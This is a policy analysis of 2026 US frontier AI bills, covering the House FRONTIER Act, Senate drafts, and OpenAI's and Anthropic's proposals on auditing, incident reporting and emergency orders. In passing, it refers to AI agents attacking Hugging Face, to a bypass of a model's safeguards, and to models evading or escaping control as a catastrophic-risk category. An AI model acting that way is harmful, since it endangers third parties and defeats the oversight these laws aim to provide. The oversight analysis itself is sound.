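The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any organisation that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To fall into either of the two higher tiers, a developer must also meet two tests, one of revenue and one of spending on AI development.

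| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, far below the $500 million a year that makes a developer large in California, so the spending test will decide most cases. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years would be large in California but in the lowest federal tier.

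Because of the bill's revenue tests, a laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $50 billion. That is an odd result for a bill about catastrophic risk, because a company could use a powerful model internally for years before selling anything. Congress could drop the revenue tests without covering many small firms, since few of them can spend $1 billion on AI.

The spending test counts money that goes into developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It does not count the cost of answering customers' questions. The same chips often do both, and the bill sets no method for dividing shared costs. A company that spends $15 billion on a data centre and uses 60% of it for training could count $9 billion and stay out of the top tier, but at 70% it would count $10.5 billion and might be in it.

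A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, but the Act defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue would not count. A court might not read the definition so literally, but adding the word "directly" would be safer.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the best reason to lower a compute threshold.

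### What the first two tiers must do

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, much as in California. Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering one that puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that breaks these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Even developers in the lowest tier could be fined, which is stricter than in California or New York.

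The bill defines an incident more broadly than those states do. Its definition covers any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which may not have been reportable under California's definition.

A large frontier developer would also have to:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that meets the Under Secretary's minimum requirements;
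- hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report;
- file a yearly disclosure statement with its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee;
- send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, which could improve on California's law. That law lets a developer adopt a weak framework and comply by following it. Requiring every framework to discuss the security of model weights would add little. A requirement that the weights be safe from a foreign intelligence service would be a safety standard, but developers might challenge it in court because the bill does not clearly authorise officials to impose such standards.

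As in New York, a large developer could not train or release a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but no official could refuse a statement on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is ten times New York's figure but still trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion. The fee would cover only the cost of running the register. Congress would have to fund auditor licensing and emergency investigations separately, and the bill authorises no money for them.

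### The licensed auditor

Very large developers would have all these duties and would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. The developers would not need a licence to train or release models, whereas the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 would have licensed developers themselves.

To qualify, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would then monitor the developer continuously, including its internal use of models:

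1. The auditor gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months it sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

2. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor how it will fix any weaknesses.

3. The auditor has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.

4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the auditor's opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

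If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the auditor must report this within seven days. If the auditor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The yearly audit in the tier below resembles the one in Illinois, which checks whether a company follows its own framework. A licensed auditor would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

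The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the test compares totals regardless of whether the developer could reasonably do more. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model would pass if its benefits were worth $5 billion a year, even if a cheap safeguard could remove most of the risk. The bill also does not specify whose benefits count or how to value a life.

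The auditor can recommend changes but cannot order them. The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond to the recommendations but does not expressly require it to carry them out, though the Under Secretary's regulations might. Because the power to stop a model stays with a public official, the bill avoids the objection to punishment by a private body that a court raised in the FINRA case.

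As in Illinois, the developer would hire its own auditor, with the same risk of leniency. Two of the bill's safeguards are useful here. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check earlier findings, and must revoke the licence of an auditor that approves a model with inadequate safeguards. (An auditor keeps its licence if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and the developer ignored it.)

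But the bill protects licensed auditors from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Firms may need some protection before they take on work in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but this much removes a strong financial reason to be careful.

A very large developer would have to hire an auditor within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first auditor able to take on a client, or within 90 days of reaching the top tier, whichever is later. If no auditor qualified for a licence, the developer would have no deadline.

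### The emergency order

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, whatever its developer's tier, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

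The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent presents that risk today, even if nobody has tried to use it that way. This reading would let the Secretary act early, but it would also give a vindictive Secretary many possible targets.

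An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.

2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer is served with it and lasts up to 45 days. It must set out the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

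3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order but can choose the hearing officer.

4. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with new findings.

5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

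The developer can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that expired after 45 days might therefore never come before a judge. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any court could consider whether officials had their facts right.

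In other ways Anthropic would have been better off. It would have received written reasons, conditions for lifting the restrictions, and deadlines for decisions. Four House members had asked about most of these in June. The Secretary would also have had to notify Congress within three days.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out June's export-control letter. But officials could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence, which was one of the grounds for that letter. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

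The Commerce Secretary would also face fewer checks than the Federal Reserve, which needs a two-thirds vote of the Financial Stability Oversight Council to act against a bank that poses a grave threat. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A final order would require a technical assessment only if the Secretary had published relevant methods, so a Secretary who published none could issue an order without an assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

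Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it could pay one such fine every day for some time. The criminal penalties are a better deterrent, because anyone who wilfully broke an order, including an executive, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

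An order could not recall weights that a developer had already published. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not someone who had downloaded the model and was running it independently.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced the same day by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would cover only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that preceded it.

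### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan started with a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. This 269-page discussion draft of 4 June also covered research, schools, fraud and jobs. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act.

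The June draft had one main tier, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A licensed auditor would have had to audit each of them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests models with companies' consent, would have overseen the system with $300 million over three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists the deadlines for reporting incidents.

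| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Main size test | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, in two tiers |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Every large developer | Very large developers only |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
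| Federal office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $300 million over three years | Under Secretary for AI Security, with no sum of money |
| State laws blocked | Those on how developers build models | Those on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would have needed a licensed auditor under the June draft, but would need at most a yearly audit by an unlicensed firm under the July bill. The July bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This is a significant loss because employees may know about a danger long before an auditor finds it.

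The biggest change for the states was that the limit on their laws became narrower but permanent. Readers had disagreed about whether the June version would override the three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not, while the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could. Trahan's office said those laws would be "federalized", which favours the law firm's reading.

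### The 2025 order and the limits of presidential power

Congress can override state law by passing a statute, which is called preemption. Its recent attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed.

President Trump then tried to pressure the states himself through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with laws that officials considered "onerous". Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order alone could not stop states from regulating AI. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil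 liberties group that opposes preemption, but he is right about the law, because the task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

Federal pressure may have influenced state AI legislation without a court victory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. EPIC said the new version had lost important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither outcome proves that federal pressure was the main cause.

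### The bar on new state duties

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the Act targets.

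States could still apply general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, even if their own states had never passed such rules.

The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, survives because its duties are not new. The federal government would answer that the bill also bars states from *enforcing* such laws, which makes more sense if it covers existing laws. The summary supports the government's reading, but judges start with the text. Congress could settle the question by naming the laws it wants to displace.

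The bar on state rules also protects every AI developer, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 training operations. The protein model ESM3 took about a hundredth of that to train. Under the bill, a state could not make the developer of such a model publish its tests for biological weapons risks, and federal law would not require it either. Limiting the bar to developers that the federal rules cover would remove this gap.

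The bill does not expressly block the harshest type of state law, a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like those in California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act. It would stop a state from requiring official approval before release, but a release ban does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, and neither do state whistleblower protections. A developer could therefore escape California's publication rules and still face a release ban if a state passed one.

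### Who objects

Safety and consumer groups attacked the limits on state law as soon as the June draft came out. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that the draft would turn the minimum level of protection into a maximum and leave states unable to deal with new dangers. Labour unions also rejected the draft, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption of state laws.

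The July bill answers part of this criticism by narrowing the subjects it covers, but it strengthens the complaint about timing. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia attacked the June draft's three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bar in H.R. 9925 has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to remove it.

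Technology companies complain instead that they cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the same debate that inconsistent requirements would be especially hard on smaller businesses. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

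The case for a single rulebook is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for frontier safety, because one framework will probably satisfy all three states with frontier laws. The smaller businesses that Schruers described do not train models with 10^26 operations. The case would be stronger if many more states passed frontier laws that defined incidents differently or set different audit rules.

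The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal so far, but warned that Congress could weaken it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the newspaper that the bill was a positive step because it treats frontier AI as needing dedicated oversight.

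### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour works the same way. California can require more, but an employer cannot pay less just because a state's own minimum is lower. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

The federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline for most incidents. The audit rules are harder to compare because Illinois uses annual revenue alone to determine which frontier developers need an audit, while the FRONTIER Act also uses AI spending. Each law covers some companies that the other misses, so neither is stricter overall. Congress could avoid this problem by comparing individual duties, which would keep both audit rules in force but give the industry less of the uniformity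 it wants.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

### After the November elections

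The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. In September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the original package could be recombined for a vote in December. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

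Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. Lau and colleagues give them at least a 259–173 majority in the next House and 56–44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The result makes Trahan's version much more likely than the original to pass the House. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair, has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

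The Senate will be harder, because even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. President Trump could also veto it, and his administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the bill would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if every House member voted, about 31 Republican representatives. Trahan can probably win a House vote without Obernolte, but she may need him and other Republicans for the bill to become law.

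The bill also competes with other proposals, including some in the Senate and a draft from Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects some openings for bipartisan agreement but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. A compromise could leave stricter state laws in force for a few years while the federal auditors start work, and then limit those laws. Republicans would gain a route to one national standard, and states would keep their own rules until a federal replacement exists.

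## The 2026 Senate bills and the companies' own drafts

Senators were also working on alternatives to the FRONTIER Act. In September 2026 the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block dangerous models. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had a separate bill that would give federal reviewers 45 days with a model before its release. Neither had become law by the end of November. OpenAI and Anthropic had written their own proposals, which differ most over who should be able to stop a release.

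### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft

The three senators had published no text by mid-September, so the known terms come from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Developers would owe a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

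The duty of care comes from accident law. The owner of a swimming pool, for example, has to take reasonable precautions against drowning, and a court can find against an owner who put up all the right signs but hired no lifeguard. Publishing a safety framework and following it, which is most of what California requires, would not by itself satisfy an AI developer's duty of care. The closest earlier model is SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed and which also required reasonable care.

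Courts usually apply a duty of care after someone has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. The senators were therefore debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent one, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For example, if the Secretary heard that a new model could break into hospital networks, the company would have to show what it had done about this. It is difficult to decide which steps are reasonable because the field has no agreed tests.

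The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have. The bill would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", but no compute or revenue figure has emerged. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. If that list is complete, the bill would not cover xAI or Meta, which also train very large models.

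The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as preventing catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. The draft would also override state AI laws, which many Democrats were bound to oppose.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement. The committee could now amend and vote on a bill only in the lame duck weeks between the election and the new Congress.

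In November Cruz was already hoping that the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Democrats will control the Senate and its committees from January, so he will have less say over the bill's text. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee to bring the Senate's AI work together. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first. A new committee could settle disputes between the existing ones, but setting it up might delay a bill that had already come close to introduction.

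### Warner's 45 days

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create an AI Safety Board and give federal reviewers access to a model 45 days before its release. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected. Two days later Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection is little evidence of how a full vote would go, because other senators did not have to take a position.

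The 45-day period amounts to an inspection, because reviewers with access to a model can find problems but cannot forbid its release. A company planning a 1 March release would have to hand the model over by 15 January. If reviewers discovered on 20 February that it could help an amateur make a virus, they could warn the company and other officials, but the company could still release it unless someone else had the power to stop the release. The waiting period would become a form of approval only if the board could refuse a release or keep extending the review.

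Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Act, would require federal access to covered models but would not require government approval or make companies fix problems found in testing. The director of the National Security Agency would share guidance, which companies could choose whether to follow. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill would cover models based on their capabilities, without a fixed compute threshold.

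Inspection could still have more effect in practice than on paper. Unlike President Trump's order of June 2026, it would not let developers opt out, and it would give officials 45 days instead of 30, which would also give them time to use other powers. With early access, the Commerce Department could have raised its concerns about Anthropic's models before they went on sale in June. A company that expected an export-control letter might also treat the reviewers' advice as an order.

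### OpenAI's blueprint

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, which OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, argued that elected governments should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into one national law, an approach it called "reverse federalism", and then stop states from regulating the same risks.

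Companies would have to test their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and reports, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI would also develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI accepted that companies should remain liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for those that follow the rules.

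Under the 2026 blueprint, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI's staff and tools would therefore limit how useful the evaluation was. If CAISI finished only half its tests on time, a company could release its model without results from the rest. The blueprint is far weaker than Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency that could take away a company's licence.

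Khan's most practical objection is that Congress could override state laws the day a bill passed, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests and the industry would need time to train auditors. That would leave a period with no state rules and no working federal ones. Congress could avoid this by leaving the state laws in force until the federal tests are ready.

She also found that the blueprint leaves important terms undefined, including "severe risk", on which its evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability rules all depend. Congress has had similar trouble with a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after the law passed, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

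In September, while its agents' attack on Hugging Face was still in the news, OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety rules. Most of the duties in its June blueprint were already compulsory, so this changed its position less than it might seem. It is less clear whether OpenAI would accept a regulator that could block a release.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposed a different approach. It would require qualified outsiders to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. It would also let a government agency block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or withdraw it from sale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs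 before they carry passengers.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The compute threshold is one-tenth of the one in California's law, which would keep the rules relevant for longer as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, the lower threshold would cover models of that ability for about 27 months longer. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with tests of what models can do.

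Anthropic's test is stricter in some cases than the House's FRONTIER Act because a company can meet it with either revenue or spending, while the Act's higher tiers require both. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would have all the duties in Anthropic's framework but would stay in the Act's lowest tier. But a company that spent $400 million a year and earned $30 million would have no duties under Anthropic's framework and would count as large under the Act, which adds up three years.

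A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, report on its risks at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. It would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

Two days after Anthropic proposed a power to block models, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's own models. In its next proposal, the company was much more cautious about that power.

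### The October draft and the federal judge

On 16 October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. A spokesperson told AFP (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*) that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

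The government could stop a model only in an emergency, and only through a court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains most of the procedure:

1. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each developer and its models. If they find an "imminent enumerated risk", they must tell the department within 72 hours.

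2. The department decides whether the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

3. If so, the department asks a federal judge in Washington to halt the model's release or use. No other federal agency can suspend it.

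Anthropic's draft and the House's FRONTIER Act use the same figures for deaths and damage but involve the courts at different stages. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order that the company can then challenge, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge. A judge can grant a temporary order within a day if the evidence is clear, but a decision could take weeks if the evidence is technical, partly secret and disputed by the company's own experts.

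The export-control letter Anthropic received in June gives it an understandable reason to want a judge to review such orders. Under its draft, officials would have had to show a court that the method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could soon cause at least $1 billion in damage or dozens of casualties, and they might well have failed. Their failure would have protected the company from a mistaken or vindictive order, but it would also have left a dangerous model on sale if the government was right about the flaw.

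A better arrangement would let an order take effect immediately and lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then act during an emergency, and a court would hear a company's objections sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

The list of dangers is also narrow. Going by Baker Botts' summary, it covers only biological threats and cyberattacks, so a model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, would not qualify. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a broader range of weapons, as well as serious crimes that a model commits without supervision.

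Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier laboratories, but considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. His assessment seems right on the power to stop a model, and probably on audits. The House bill's licensed auditors would judge whether safeguards are adequate, and its emergency orders could stop a model's development as well as its release. Anthropic's draft is better on whistleblowers, but that does not make up for the difference.

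### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published an essay that asked for much more than his company's draft had. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, lists five principles for legislation:

- Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
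- The government, or outsiders it has approved, test and audit the models. The authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
- Models that reach a given level of ability must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

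The second and fifth principles would give the government something close to a licensing power, although Amodei did not explicitly ask for a licence. The fourth is new among the proposals for the largest developers. It is meant to keep people involved in AI research by giving them time to study one model before it helps build another.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
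|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A government agency | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The authorities, through a defined procedure |
| On what grounds | Unacceptable risk | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or failure to meet safety standards |
| What they could stop | Release and continued sale | Release or use | Release, training and internal use |
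| State laws | Full authority for states unless there is a strong federal law | Some overridden | States free to go further in most areas |

Critics questioned the principles and whether they were sincere. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Bullock called the essay very good but said Anthropic had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", the October draft, which did none of what the essay recommends.

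Anthropic has done some of this voluntarily. It postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve security and the model's behaviour, and it began testing its own waiting period. That period lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law. That length is reasonable for a first trial, but a company acting alone also has a strong reason to keep the delay short, which supports Amodei's argument for a rule that binds its competitors too.

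### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

Before Anthropic's draft appeared, senators had already heard the charge that companies were writing their own rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allies including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. From the right, Terry (2026) complained in the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wanted the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company.

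The companies can correctly reply that no federal law imposes the duties they are asking for. The federal testing and reporting measures of 2026 are voluntary or specify no penalty. Either company's proposal would, for the first time, make it a violation of federal law for a developer to refuse independent evaluation. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

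The three state laws already impose many of these duties or soon will, and both OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft would remove state rules. For a company that already has to follow all three laws, the additional burden is therefore much smaller than a comparison with federal law suggests. OpenAI's blueprint would make the state duties national and add an evaluation that cannot stop a release, but it would bar states from going further. Anthropic's draft adds more, including an emergency power that no state has, but it would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

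The companies would also keep considerable control after a law passed. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its test methods with developers. Khan argues that the government could acquire the necessary talent and do the work itself. With only about five frontier laboratories, she argues, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry. She also warns that the most technically capable company will always have influence over a regulator that keeps updating its standards. Public consultation before each change would help but would slow the changes.

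California law requires companies to follow frameworks they have drafted, so they already write their own rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He sees the first as written for the law and the second as the one "for real". He also doubts that legislators could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. These points are a strong argument for minimum standards set by the government, such as those in the FRONTIER Act and in Amodei's fifth principle.

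Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so deciding case by case could give companies a "stamp of approval" while they carry on dangerously. If they are right, it makes little difference who drafts the tests. An imperfect test would still catch some dangerous models, provided officials could act on the result and did not present a pass as proof of safety.

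The charge is a fair warning about the drafts, but it does not yet describe the law, because Congress has adopted none of them. How the companies respond to bills written by others will be better evidence. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and, according to The Decoder, the New York and Illinois laws, so Bullock goes too far when he says its whole lobbying record points towards avoiding oversight. But none of those laws lets an official stop a model. As a test, Bullock has proposed that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

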